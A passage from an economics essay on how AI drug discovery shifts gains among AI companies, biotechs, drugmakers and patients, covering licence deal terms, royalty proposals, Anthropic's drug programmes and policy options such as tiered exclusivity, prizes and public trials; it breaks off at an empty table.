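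Defenders of the industry object that such studies stop too early. *Is the price right?* notes that most assessments assume a drug's price never falls, even after copies arrive. *The value of innovation under value-based pricing* gives the example of a drug that costs the NHS £35,000 per patient a year. If its price stays the same, it causes a net loss of 700 years of health over 33 years. If copies arrive when the patent expires, it produces a net gain of 12,000, and the company keeps 12% of the value. The objection to Naci and colleagues is fair, because only 35 of their 183 drugs had copies by 2020 and patients will benefit from copies of the others later. They tested for lower prices after copies arrived and found little difference, but only within the years they studied. The results of Woods and colleagues are harder to answer, because they count the years after the patent and still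 find that patients lost more health than they gained from most of the cancer drugs.

The ABPI, the industry's British trade association, adds in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that companies pay back what the NHS spends on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. Naci and colleagues left these repayments out because they were small between 2000 and 2020. Larger repayments would move part of the surplus back to the NHS, but NICE recently raised the price it accepts, which has the opposite effect.

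### Which of these patterns AI may repeat

Eroom's law is the most direct warning for AI. Large drugmakers can buy access to the same AI models, as they could buy the same screening robots, and they may again spend the saving on more candidates. Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term because its progress was mostly in chemistry, while drug research was short of good tests of whether a drug will help patients. He wrote this before the current models, which have progressed faster in designing molecules than he expected, but there are still too few trial results to tell whether AI has also improved the choice of target.

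Combinatorial chemistry could only supply more compounds, but companies now also use AI to search genetic data for better targets and to plan trials. In the laboratory test example, those uses would raise the correlation instead of the number of candidates. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 would make the best scorer of 10,000 candidates about a third better, a larger gain than testing a hundred times as many would bring.

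The speed of the vaccines will be hard to repeat. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, which leaves AI little to improve in the design step. The rest of the year depended on public money, a promised buyer and a disease that infected many volunteers within weeks. A drug for a slow disease of the lungs or brain has none of these advantages. Governments could supply the money and the promise to buy for other diseases, and could ask for a lower price in return. The US government did not secure a lower price for the years after the emergency.

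Like Myriad with its database, drugmakers and AI companies can keep the results of their experiments private, and they can train models on them. This data can protect a seller after its patent is gone, and no court ruling opens it to competitors. Manufacturing can also be a barrier, as it was for insulin, which few companies could make. Here AI may help buyers, because companies that develop biosimilars can also use it to work out a manufacturing process or prepare documents for the regulator.

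The fall in HIV drug prices in poorer countries is the hardest of these outcomes to repeat, because the Indian law that made it possible has changed. India has granted patents on medicines since 2005 under the TRIPS treaty, so cheap copies of a new drug now usually depend on the patent owner's permission. Gilead's lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, has a US list price of $28,218 a year. Gilead has licensed six companies to make copies for 120 mostly poorer countries, and two of the companies plan to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. The licences exclude Brazil, although Gilead tested the drug there.

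## How AI companies, biotechs and drugmakers split the gains

In the running example, patients pay 55 during the monopoly whether the profit goes to a large drugmaker, the biotech that designed the molecule or the company whose AI model the biotech used. The split still affects which drugs get developed, because a company won't spend money on a discovery if it expects to earn nothing from it.

### Teece's theory

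The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors often earn little from successful inventions. One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI developed. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Hospitals needed training, maintenance and quick repairs, and General Electric already had the staff to provide them.

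In Teece's account, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it. An inventor whose work is hard to copy can hire whatever it lacks and still keep most of the profit. When copying is easy, the owners of the complementary assets have the advantage if those assets are scarce. The owner of a specialised sales and service network can demand a large share because the network takes years to build, while ordinary factory space earns its owner nothing extra because many suppliers offer it.

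In the running example, the drug earns 28,350 during its monopoly and costs 20,000 to research. Using the 2010 model's proportions, about 10,700 of that cost is for trials and review, and the other 9,300 is for everything before human trials. If AI halves those earlier costs, a molecule ready for trials costs 4,650. Subtracting that and the cost of trials and review from the drug's earnings leaves a rent of 13,000 to divide.

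| What is scarce | Price of the molecule | Designer's rent | Drugmaker's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good molecules: several drugmakers bid for one | 17,650 | 13,000 | 0 |
| Ability to run trials and sell: several designers approach one drugmaker | 4,650 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Both, and the two sides split the rent equally | 11,150 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

The maker of the AI model could charge the designer at most 4,650, because the designer could go back to the old method. Arrow found the same limit for the inventor of any cost-saving method. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the charge down towards the cost of computing.

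### What each kind of company holds

Patents protect molecules unusually well, so a biotech with a good molecule is in a stronger position than EMI was. The general ability to design molecules has no such protection. By July 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had products for drug research, and a drugmaker can combine tools from several suppliers (袁 2026, *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年*). Shared resources also make entry easier. 滕 and 王 describe a project announced in October 2026 by the research organisation Biohub, Google DeepMind, Meta, Isomorphic and others, which will put about $1.8 billion in funding, computing and data into life science research.

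Model makers control who may use their strongest systems for biology. Anthropic limits what its models will do in this field for safety reasons and runs a verification programme that gives trusted institutions looser limits, according to 龙. A drugmaker that needs the restricted abilities has fewer suppliers to choose from, at least until competitors offer the same.

Specialist design firms own patents on particular molecules and, in some cases, private experimental data. Recursion, for example, works with Roche's subsidiary Genentech on about 30 million images of nerve cells. In August 2026 the two companies moved a target from that work into an early drug programme. 滕 and 王 expect such data to give a firm more lasting bargaining power than its models do.

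袁 reports a *Wall Street Journal* argument from July 2026 that large drugmakers may gain more from AI than the AI companies will, because they have private data, laboratories and worldwide trial operations. The data include unpublished failed experiments, and a model trained only on published results would learn little about what doesn't work.

A newcomer can hire a contract research company to run its trials, as many biotechs do, since these companies work for any client that can pay. It has more trouble getting the money for a phase III trial, experience with regulators, and a sales force that doctors and insurers already deal with.

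### What the contracts pay

Under a typical licence, the drugmaker pays some money up front, more at each milestone (such as the start of a trial, an approval or a sales target), and then a percentage of sales as a royalty. Announcements usually highlight the total of the up-front payment and all possible milestone payments.

In March 2026 Eli Lilly acquired exclusive worldwide rights to develop, make and sell certain Insilico drug candidates. 滕 and 王 give the terms as $115 million up front out of a possible $2.75 billion, plus tiered royalties. The other $2.635 billion depends on progress in development, approval and sales. If a tenth of it is paid, Insilico would receive about $379 million in total before royalties, or 14% of the maximum. If those later payments arrive eight years after signing on average, discounting them at 10% a year reduces the total to about $238 million.

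One in ten is a reasonable guess for the odds of payment. In the 2010 cost model, about 8% of the drugs that start animal tests win approval. Payments for early steps are more likely than that, and payments for high sales are less likely. The headline figure also leaves out royalties. If one of the drugs sold $1 billion a year for ten years and Lilly paid 10% of that, Insilico would receive another $1 billion, which has an expected value of $100 million at odds of one in ten.

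Other deals are structured similarly. Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced that Lilly would pay it $45 million up front, up to $1.7 billion in milestones, and royalties up to low double-digit percentages. In the same month it announced a deal with Novartis on three targets. Novartis would also pay some research costs and royalties from mid-single-digit to low double-digit percentages, according to Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024). The table also includes a deal between AstraZeneca and the Chinese company CSPC, which 袁 uses to show how little drugmakers commit up front.

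| Deal | Up front | Largest possible total, without royalties | Up-front share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca and CSPC | $110 million | $5.33 billion | 2.1% |
| Lilly and Isomorphic, 2024 | $45 million | $1.75 billion | 2.6% |
| Novartis and Isomorphic, 2024 | $37.5 million | $1.24 billion | 3.0% |
| Lilly and Insilico, 2026 | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4.2% |

Insilico's higher share makes sense, since Lilly was buying the rights to existing candidates, while Isomorphic still had to find its molecules. Low up-front shares don't prove that drugmakers are exploiting the designers. If a drug will be worth $3 billion at approval, then with the costs, success rates and 11% cost of capital in the 2010 model, a candidate is worth the following amounts during development.

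| Next stage | Chance of approval | Value of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | 8% | $56 million |
| Phase I | 12% | $98 million |
| Phase II | 22% | $245 million |
| Phase III | 64% | $1,087 million |

A biotech that sells such a candidate for $56 million before animal tests gets a fair price. The buyer usually loses its money, but earns 11% a year on average. Waiting until after phase II raises the price almost twentyfold, but most candidates never get that far, and the biotech has to pay for the trials.

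If AI produces better drugs, so that the same candidate has a 50% chance of passing phase II instead of 34%, it is worth about $94 million before animal tests. A drugmaker has no reason to pay the extra $38 million until trials show that the odds have improved. A design firm that believes in its own molecules should therefore keep some of them through phase II if it can find the money.

### How design firms are using their money

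Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion, but has not disclosed its valuation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it would spend some of the latest round on its own infrastructure for clinical development. It is working on both partnered drugs and drugs it owns outright, and was still preparing for its first human trials.

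The size of the round suggests that investors expect profits from drugs Isomorphic owns. To return 11% a year, $5 billion has to grow to about $14 billion in ten years. The two 2024 deals would pay Isomorphic less than $3 billion even if every milestone came due, plus royalties on the drugmakers' sales.

The company also continues to sign partnerships. Two days after announcing the $5 billion, it agreed to design small molecules against a cancer target for Merck. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) describes a division of labour close to Teece's account. Isomorphic supplies the designs, and Merck provides data for the design software and handles animal tests, trials, manufacturing and sales.

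Insilico shows how a firm can move from selling tools to selling drugs. Lilly first bought its software, then did joint research with it, and finally licensed its drug candidates. Insilico had revenue of $56 million in 2025 and $106 million in the first half of 2026, according to 滕 and 王. Drug discovery and development brought in 87% of revenue in 2025 and 97% in the first half of 2026. Everything else, presumably including software, brought in about $7 million and $3 million respectively. Licence income is erratic, which is why total revenue fell by 34.5% in 2025 and then nearly quadrupled year on year in the first half of 2026.

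滕 and 王 add that large drugmakers can be choosier as AI firms offer more early candidates, so faster discovery does not necessarily raise the price of each candidate. This moves the designers from the top row of the first table towards the middle row.

### Charging for use or taking a royalty

Companies that make general-purpose models can charge for access, take a share of what customers discover, or develop drugs themselves. So far, they appear to do most of their business with drugmakers by charging for access. Novo Nordisk agreed in September 2026 to test Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, on parts of its research and development, and to use Anthropic's models in its software work. Novo did not disclose the financial terms (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*).

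When several AI companies compete and charge for use, their customers get most of the benefit. At Enveda, Claude saved reviewers more than 22 hours on a set of manufacturing documents. If their time is worth $100 an hour, that saved over $2,200, and Enveda would not pay more than that. With competing suppliers, it would probably pay much less. If AI halved the cost of discovery, it would save about $337 million per approved drug in the 2010 model, but an AI company that charged close to its computing costs would get little of that money.

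OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "value sharing" at Davos in January 2026 and suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovered with its technology, The Information reported. She also mentioned licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices linked to results in a blog post. Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant possible agreements with large organisations that had shown interest. He said OpenAI was not making such agreements at the time and that any future ones would not affect individual users (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*).

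On 3 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cover a drug developer's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return. OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

The next day, in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) compared the offer to giving Stephen King free word-processing software in exchange for royalties on his next novel. He argues that clinical trials are the bottleneck in medicine, that AI-designed drugs do better in phase I but are no more likely to win approval, and that AI would make trials only slightly cheaper.

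Too few AI-derived drugs have phase II results to show that their odds of success are no better than those of other drugs. Isomorphic can ask for a royalty because it delivers a particular molecule that nobody else has. A company that supplies a general model such as Claude has a much weaker claim, because a drugmaker could use a different model, just as a novelist could use a different word processor. Claude's protein designs do contribute more to a drug than a word processor does to a novel.

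Altman presents the exchange of free computing for a share of a drug's value as a way to invest in research that needs a lot of capital. Suppose OpenAI gives a biotech $10 million of computing just before a candidate enters animal tests. The drug has an 8% chance of approval, and approval is nine years away. To earn an average of 11% a year, OpenAI would need about $320 million from each drug that succeeds, or about a tenth of the value of a $3 billion drug. A biotech whose investors accept 11% would do equally well by paying for the computing itself, so the offer would mainly attract biotechs that can't raise money or can do so only on worse terms. OpenAI would then earn a return on its capital, as any other investor could.

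A royalty would hardly affect patients. If the seller in the running example had to pay a royalty of 10% of its sales, its most profitable price would rise from 55 to about 55.6.

### Owning drugs

Anthropic has gone furthest towards owning drugs among the companies that sell general-purpose models. In April 2026 it bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million in stock (Ellis-Taitt, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, 2026). In July it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on two rare muscle diseases, for an undisclosed price. Mithril's two programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes (字母榜, *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了*, 2026). Anthropic has also built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, which its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab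 As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

Anthropic announced in July that it would study overlooked diseases (WTOP's *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026)). Kauderer-Abrams says it will focus on diseases that harm many people but have attracted little commercial interest, 袁 reports. This focus also makes business sense for a newcomer. A drug for a rare disease usually needs smaller trials and fewer salespeople, so a company without a drugmaker's assets is at less of a disadvantage. The drug would also qualify for US rare-disease incentives. And Anthropic would rarely compete with customers such as Novo and Bristol Myers Squibb, which might hesitate to share data with a rival.

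Anthropic's investors may want more than that. The company announced its drug programmes the day after it filed to go public. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes curing disease as part of the company's plan to sustain growth and make a profit. If so, Anthropic will find it hard to stay with diseases that existing companies consider unprofitable. OpenAI has bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes, and Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects one of the leading AI companies to buy a drugmaker in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt.

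Investors might also own the drugs directly and rent everything else. The Column Group, an investment firm that works with Anthropic, is setting up a company called Pleiades to run more drug programmes, and more complex ones, with a small team. The two firms are reportedly testing whether cheaper and faster discovery would persuade investors to back riskier projects. If it does, more of the gain could go to investors.

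### Two predictions

One prediction is that large drugmakers will keep most of the industry's share, because AI makes molecules plentiful while trials remain scarce. The contracts are consistent with this prediction. Drugmakers commit 2% to 4% of a deal's headline value, keep control of development and pay royalties of about 10% of sales or less. Merck, for example, kept all of the development in its deal for Isomorphic's designs.

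Even if trials are the bottleneck, the drugmakers that run them may not get richer. There are many large drugmakers, and if a dozen of them can run the same trial, designers with a good molecule can make them bid against each other. Drugmakers also compete for sales. When screening robots made laboratory work cheaper, they spent the savings on more candidates and ended up with lower returns. Much of the money may instead go to hospitals, contract research companies and failed projects.

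The other prediction is that model makers will win once AI also does the development work. Teece's theory supports this if the drugmakers' advantage lies mainly in their organisation. Planning a trial, preparing documents for regulators and managing suppliers are skilled office work, and Claude already does some of it at Enveda and Bristol Myers Squibb. Mithril reached mouse tests with one full-time employee, although it also had venture capital, part-time scientific advisers and outside laboratories. 龙 reports that Anthropic plans to extend Claude's role into human trials.

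This prediction depends on more than capable AI. Someone still has to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results, and model makers don't own hospitals. The prediction also holds only if the work depends on a model that rivals can't match. If three companies sell AI that can run a development programme, the price of that work falls towards the cost of computing. The gain then goes to the owners of the remaining scarce assets, perhaps patented molecules or patient data, or to patients if many new companies enter. A model maker could avoid this competition by keeping its best system for its own drug programmes, although it would lose the income from selling access.

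### Evidence that would tell them apart

The terms of new contracts should show which prediction is closer to the truth, before any of these drugs reaches patients.

| Measure | Terms so far | If drugmakers win | If model makers win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty on AI-designed molecules | mid-single to low double digits | stays there or falls | rises, or becomes an equal share of profit |
| Up-front share of the headline | 2% to 4% | stays low | rises for candidates at the same stage |
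| Price of model access | often undisclosed | close to the cost of computing | far above it, or a share of sales |
| Owner of the drug in phase III | usually a large drugmaker | the same | more often an AI company |

The up-front share can mislead because companies can add unlikely sales milestones to a contract to make the total look impressive, which lowers the share without changing what anyone receives. The up-front payment per molecule is a better guide, provided the molecules are at the same stage. Higher royalties could also mean that design firms are gaining, and firms such as Insilico both buy general models and compete with their makers. A royalty paid to a company that supplied only the model would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI had none when Altman proposed the idea.

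Data rights may matter as much as money. 滕 and 王 list the questions these contracts settle, including who decides whether a drug moves to the next stage, who keeps the data and patents if a project stops, and whether a partner may use what it learned in other research. If drugmakers let model makers train on their unpublished trial results, they would give up one of their scarcest assets. If drugmakers refuse, each will probably try to combine a rented model with its own data, and model makers will have to build up their own.

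Evidence from finished drugs will take much longer. Anthropic doesn't expect to start human trials before the end of 2028. Trials and review take eight years in the 2010 model, so its first approval would come around the end of 2036, unless the rare diseases it has chosen allow shorter trials. By then, contracts will have fixed how some companies divide the profit on drugs that sell into the 2040s.

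## Proposals to change who gains

Contracts between AI companies and drugmakers divide a profit whose size depends on the law. A government can leave more of the surplus with patients and payers by shortening the monopoly on new drugs, paying companies in some other way, doing more of the research itself, or attaching conditions to the help it gives.

### Shorter exclusivity for drugs found with AI

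Cheaper research would weaken the industry's case for long protection. *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (Villarreal, 2026) proposes that Congress create tiers of regulatory exclusivity based on "measurable efficiency gains attributable to AI".

The idea that cheaper research could justify shorter exclusivity is older than today's AI models. In *Reconsidering the Rationale for the Duration of Data Exclusivity* (2020), Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas asked whether biological drugs still need twelve years of exclusivity when technology is making research cheaper. Two of the three had ties to the generic drug makers' trade association. *AI (Re)Defining Pharmaceutical Exclusivities* (2022) went further, arguing that AI and other technologies had already made trials quicker and cheaper. That claim was premature, since the average cost of a new drug at the largest companies was still rising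 in 2025.

Suppose AI cuts the research cost in the running example from 20,000 to 12,400, the largest saving in the 2010 cost model. A tier would have to shorten the monopoly from fourteen years to about ten and a quarter to leave the company with its old rent of 8,350. The company would give up the 7,600 it had saved, and buyers would gain 11,400. But no company would then develop the half-size drug, because it would earn about 10,400 and cost 12,400 to research. Even if the tier took back only half of the saving, the half-size drug would fall just short of breaking even.

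Regulatory exclusivity also seldom determines when copies can enter the market, because patents usually last longer. A chemical drug approved ten years after its patent filing can have fourteen years of patent protection left, so cutting its exclusivity from five years to three changes nothing unless the patent is invalidated. Tiered exclusivity would matter more for biological drugs with weak patents, and for drugs that cannot be patented because AI did too much of the inventing. If an unpatented biological drug got eight years of exclusivity instead of twelve, buyers would gain 12,150, and the company would still earn a rent of 3,800 if research cost 12,400.

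Measuring the savings is hard. A regulator would have to know what the research would have cost without AI, and companies rarely track discovery costs drug by drug. A project can also be cheap because the target was easy.

Companies would also have a strong reason to hide their use of AI. If a tier takes back the whole saving, a company gains nothing by using AI openly and 7,600 by concealing it. A company that saved less than the saving assumed for its tier would lose money by disclosing its use of AI. Drug companies already disclose little; Rai counted four mentions of AI in 135 patents.

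Regulators would not need to detect AI use if Congress shortened protection for every new drug once audited average costs had fallen. A company that used AI well would keep its advantage over slower rivals, but companies working on diseases where AI helps little would lose out. Garrison, writing for Medicines Law & Policy, raises the possibility of basing protection on how much a company invested. This would also avoid asking which tools the company used, but it would reward spending and so weaken the incentive to adopt AI.

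Congress has varied exclusivity before. Zhao describes the GAIN Act, which gave extra years to small-molecule antibiotics and antifungal drugs but not to antivirals or vaccines. A regulator can easily check whether a drug is an antibiotic, but it would be much harder to check how much AI contributed to the drug.

### Exclusivity from the regulator instead of patents

Durvasula and Ouellette would give each drug one exclusivity period, starting when the FDA approves it. After that, the company could not use its patents to block copies. Buyers would gain from an end to patent thickets, and both sides would save on litigation. The regulator would not need to identify a human inventor, so doubts about who invented an AI-designed molecule would matter much less.

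Their economic model starts with a drug's yearly value to society, v. This is the number of patients multiplied by the years of life the drug adds for each, compared with existing treatments, at $100,000 a year. The measure gives the same weight to a year of life whether or not the patient has a disability. Let p be the chance of success, c the cost of development, T the number of years the drug stays useful, t the length of exclusivity and δ the share of the value lost each year because some patients cannot afford the monopoly price. The expected net benefit is

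p × v × (T − δ × t) − c

A company instead decides by whether its expected monopoly profit covers the cost. The model compares four hypothetical drugs, each with a 10% chance of success, twenty useful years and a 30% loss during exclusivity. The last column adds the effect of a 38% saving.

| Drug | Years of life added per patient | Value a year | Profit a year | Development cost | Shortest profitable exclusivity | With cost 38% lower |
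|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | $8.5 billion | $800 million | $300 million | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| B | 1.2 | $3.6 billion | $500 million | $600 million | 12 years | 7.4 years |
| C | 0.5 | $500 million | $750 million | $200 million | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| D | 0.1 | $200 million | $800 million | $400 million | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Drug D, the hypothetical drug described earlier, is profitable but leaves society worse off. Granting exclusivity only to drugs that add at least half a year per patient would exclude it. Raising the threshold to one year would also exclude C, which is worth having. Any single threshold admits some drugs that leave society worse off and excludes some that are worth having. If D helped 100,000 patients a year instead of 20,000, it would have a net benefit of $1.3 billion, but the half-year rule would still exclude it.

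The length of exclusivity involves a similar trade-off. Durvasula and Ouellette compare five, ten, fifteen and twenty years. Ten years brings no drug to market that five would not. Fifteen years makes B profitable, a gain of $4.98 billion, but adds $2.7 billion in losses on A and C. Twenty years only adds more losses. Twelve years, the shortest period that makes B profitable, does better than any of the four. They also suggest it as a starting point because it matches the protection of biological drugs and the average exclusivity drugs get today.

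If AI cut development costs by 38%, eight years would be enough for A, B and C, and each additional year would cost society an expected $378 million across the three. D would then have a small net benefit too. But the model adds up gains regardless of who gets them, and buyers of D would still pay four times what its benefits are worth.

A version of the plan appeared in the MODDERN Cures Act, a 2013 bill that offered fifteen years of exclusivity to drugs for unmet medical needs if the company waived its patents against generic makers. The bill had 95 cosponsors, almost evenly split between the parties. A similar provision was in drafts of the 21st Century Cures Act, but Congress dropped it before passing the law in 2016.

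The legal scholar Scott Hemphill told Congress in 2014 that fifteen years would "serve as a floor, not a ceiling". A company that expected its patents to last longer would keep them, and one that expected them to end sooner would switch. In the running example, a drug that moved from nine years of monopoly to fifteen would cost its buyers 18,225, while the owner of a drug with patent protection as long as Humira's would keep its patents.

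Making the switch compulsory would probably breach the TRIPS treaty and invite a constitutional challenge, so Durvasula and Ouellette propose making patents less attractive instead. Companies that kept their patents could lose other exclusivity periods and research tax credits. Medicare could refuse to cover their drugs or negotiate prices much earlier. Federal health programmes account for over 40% of US spending on prescription drugs, so few companies could ignore such terms. But Congress would have to pass the strong version, because a weak one would have the effect Hemphill feared.

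Drug companies might accept a single exclusivity period per drug because it would start at approval, so long trials would no longer use it up, and they would know in advance when copies could arrive. Bob Armitage, a former general counsel of Eli Lilly, has called the current system "bad policy". Alfred Engelberg, who designed the rules for patent challenges on behalf of generic makers, also wants a single period. The views of two retired negotiators are weak evidence of what today's companies want, particularly those with a best-selling drug and a hundred patents. Patents would remain as a fallback in case a later government cut the exclusivity, and the inventor of a molecule could still sue the company that brought it to market for a share of the profit.

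Syed proposes a similar choice with some different terms. Drugs that promise a significant advance would get stronger protection than others, although a close runner-up in a race would count as an advance. A company could also get "testing exclusivity" from the start of human trials, so that nobody else would run the same expensive trials on the same molecule. In return, it would eventually have to publish its trial data, which would help AI companies and new biotechs train models.

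Syed leaves the length open because he doubts anyone can calculate the best one. Before Congress set the period for biological drugs at twelve years, economists working for the original manufacturers had recommended twelve to fourteen, and those working for generic makers had recommended five.

### Paying for research without a monopoly

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1998 that governments buy patents and let anyone make the product. To find a fair price, the government would auction each patent. Usually it would then pay the inventor the winning bid plus a fixed markup. In a few cases, picked at random, the highest bidder would get the patent, which would give bidders a reason to offer what they think it is worth.

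In the running example, a buyout at the start would cost 28,350, the company's profit over fourteen years. Buyers would gain 42,525 from the lower price, and the difference between the two figures is the deadweight loss. The buyout is worthwhile if raising 1 in taxes costs the economy less than 1.5. But it does not pass on savings from AI, because the bids are based on the drug's future profit, not its research cost.

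France bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in 1839 and gave the process to the public. No government has used Kremer's auctions for drugs. His markup rests on the usual assumption that an invention is worth more to society than to its owner, but insurance can make a drug worth more to its owner than to society, as with drug D. A government could address this problem by capping its payment at the value of the health gained.

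Prizes also separate the reward from the price, but the government sets the amount. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2011 to replace drug patents with prizes, but it did not pass. Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million in 2014 for a quick test to guide antibiotic use, and was won ten years later. The sum was small next to the cost of a drug, so the result is weak evidence about whether prizes could fund drug development.

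In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet or is not yet available to them. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses and agreed to charge a low price afterwards. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had been vaccinated, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were already far along in development when the programme began, so the programme is better evidence that commitments speed up supply than that they lead to new inventions.

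Antibiotics need a different kind of payment because doctors should hold new ones in reserve, which means few sales. Under a subscription, a health service pays a fixed yearly fee however much it uses. The NHS tried this in England with two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. The fee depended mainly on an assessment of each drug's value to the health service, according to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*. Hospitals still paid for what they used, and the NHS subtracted those amounts from its payments to the companies.

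The NHS pilot paid £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, and the fee could double for the best drugs in the expanded scheme, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*. Both antibiotics were already on sale, so the pilot showed that such contracts are workable but not that they lead to new drugs. Even £20 million a year for ten years is far less than any estimate of the average research cost of a drug, so Britain's payments could support a new antibiotic only if other countries paid their share.

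The expanded antimicrobial subscription contracts were due to start on 1 April 2026 (tender notice, Contracts Finder, 2024). In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that a panel was still assessing the products (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026), and the contracts will now start in 2027 (Marshall, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*, 2026). The EU's pharmaceutical reform, adopted on 25 November 2026, includes a voluntary subscription model, which the German Center for Infection Research urges Germany to put into practice (*EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, 2026).

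A lump sum has also lowered the price of a drug that many people need. In 2015 Australia agreed to pay about A$1 billion over five years for as many hepatitis C treatments as its patients required. Suerie Moon and Elise Erickson later estimated the cost at less than A$10,000 a patient.

All of these plans require a government to keep its word. Once a drug exists, voters will want it cheaply, and a company that expects the government to break its promise will not invest. Durvasula and Ouellette use this argument to support keeping patents as a fallback. Binding contracts help. For example, donors for the pneumococcal vaccines signed theirs before the manufacturers had to supply anything.

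### Public laboratories and public trials

Dosi and colleagues simulated 100 drug companies and one public laboratory over 100 periods to test what the laboratory would add. Diseases differ in severity, number of patients and patients' ability to pay. Companies prefer diseases with high expected sales, while the laboratory spends most on diseases that are severe and widespread. A patent lasts twenty periods and blocks rivals from selling similar products as well as copies. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 100 times.

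They started with a laboratory that publishes its discoveries for anyone to use. It improved every measure of innovation and found about 30% of the first treatments for new kinds of disease, somewhat more than the 24% of new drugs that one study traced to universities in real life. They then changed the rules:

- When the laboratory sold its patents for a fixed price or a share of the profits, the results were no better and on some measures worse, because the buyers could block other companies.
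- A cap on the buyers' markups, together with public spending on neglected diseases, did not fully make up for this.
- When companies also had to give up patents and accept capped markups in priority areas, prices per innovation fell by more than half. Companies' profitability was about the same as with no public sector at all.
- Adding prizes raised innovation slightly further and left profitability 7% lower than with no public sector.

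Total public spending rose under the last two sets of rules. Spending per discovery, weighted by severity and patients, was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The simulation's main weakness is that companies always spend 10% of their sales on research. They never drop a project because they expect lower profits, although the industry says real companies would. In the version with prizes, the researchers also assumed that winners would spend more. Dubois and colleagues' estimate suggests that real companies respond only modestly to lower revenue, so the fixed 10% rate is less extreme than it looks, but it still favours the public plans. The finding about patents on public research depends less on that rate, since companies in both versions follow the same spending rule.

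Public money might do more in trials than in discovery, because AI is making molecules plentiful. Syed sees merit in a larger public role in trials, and Durvasula and Ouellette suggest a federal clinical trial network. In Britain, for example, the publicly funded RECOVERY trial took about three months in 2020 to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

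In the running example, trials and review cost 10,700 per approved drug, including failures. If the state paid for them and the designer received 6,500 for a molecule that cost 4,650 to find with AI, the total would be 17,200. Buyers would pay 10 from the first day and gain 42,525 compared with a fourteen-year monopoly. The state would have to choose which molecules to test, and officials may choose worse than companies risking their own money. US politics are also unfavourable, as grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, fell by $2.3 billion in the first months of the second Trump administration.

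### Conditions on public money and data

Governments could leave the research to companies but attach conditions to their help. From 1989 to 1995, the National Institutes of Health required companies in joint research agreements to charge a reasonable price for the resulting drugs. It dropped the rule because companies were avoiding the agreements. The number of agreements then rose sharply, although part of the rise came from a new, smaller type of agreement.

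Price terms can work when the public side has something companies badly want. Oxford University licensed its Covid-19 vaccine to AstraZeneca on the understanding that the company would make no profit on it during the pandemic, and the vaccine sold for a few dollars a dose. Medicines Law & Policy reports that Chile's Congress approved a technology transfer bill in June 2026 with commitments on socially responsible licensing. Such terms have limited reach in the United States, because few drugs rely directly on a patent from federally funded research.

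Royalties and public shareholdings return money to taxpayers but don't lower prices. If the seller in the example paid the state 10% of its sales, the state would collect about 3,460 over fourteen years, and the price would hardly change. Emory University sold its royalties on the HIV drug emtricitabine for $525 million in 2005, and patients paid the same as before. Shares carry more risk. Germany paid €300 million for about 23% of the vaccine company CureVac in 2020, and CureVac abandoned its first Covid-19 vaccine the next year after a disappointing trial.

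AI companies need public goods too, such as health records and databases of protein structures. A government could require a company that uses public health records to accept a price limit on any drug that results. Tracing a drug back to the records would be difficult, because a general model learns from many sources. The limit would be easier to enforce if it were a condition of access to the records and covered every drug the company later owned for the diseases in them.

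A company could also voluntarily promise low prices. Anthropic's focus on overlooked diseases affects which drugs it develops, but does not by itself limit what patients pay. A promise on price would have little effect unless it bound whichever company ends up selling the drug.

### Small savings and large ones

Nobody knows how far AI will lower the cost of research, so the table shows how each plan would do at either extreme. It uses the running example, with research costs falling from 20,000 to 19,000 or to 6,000.

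| Proposal | Costs fall by 5% | Costs fall by 70% |
|---|---|---|
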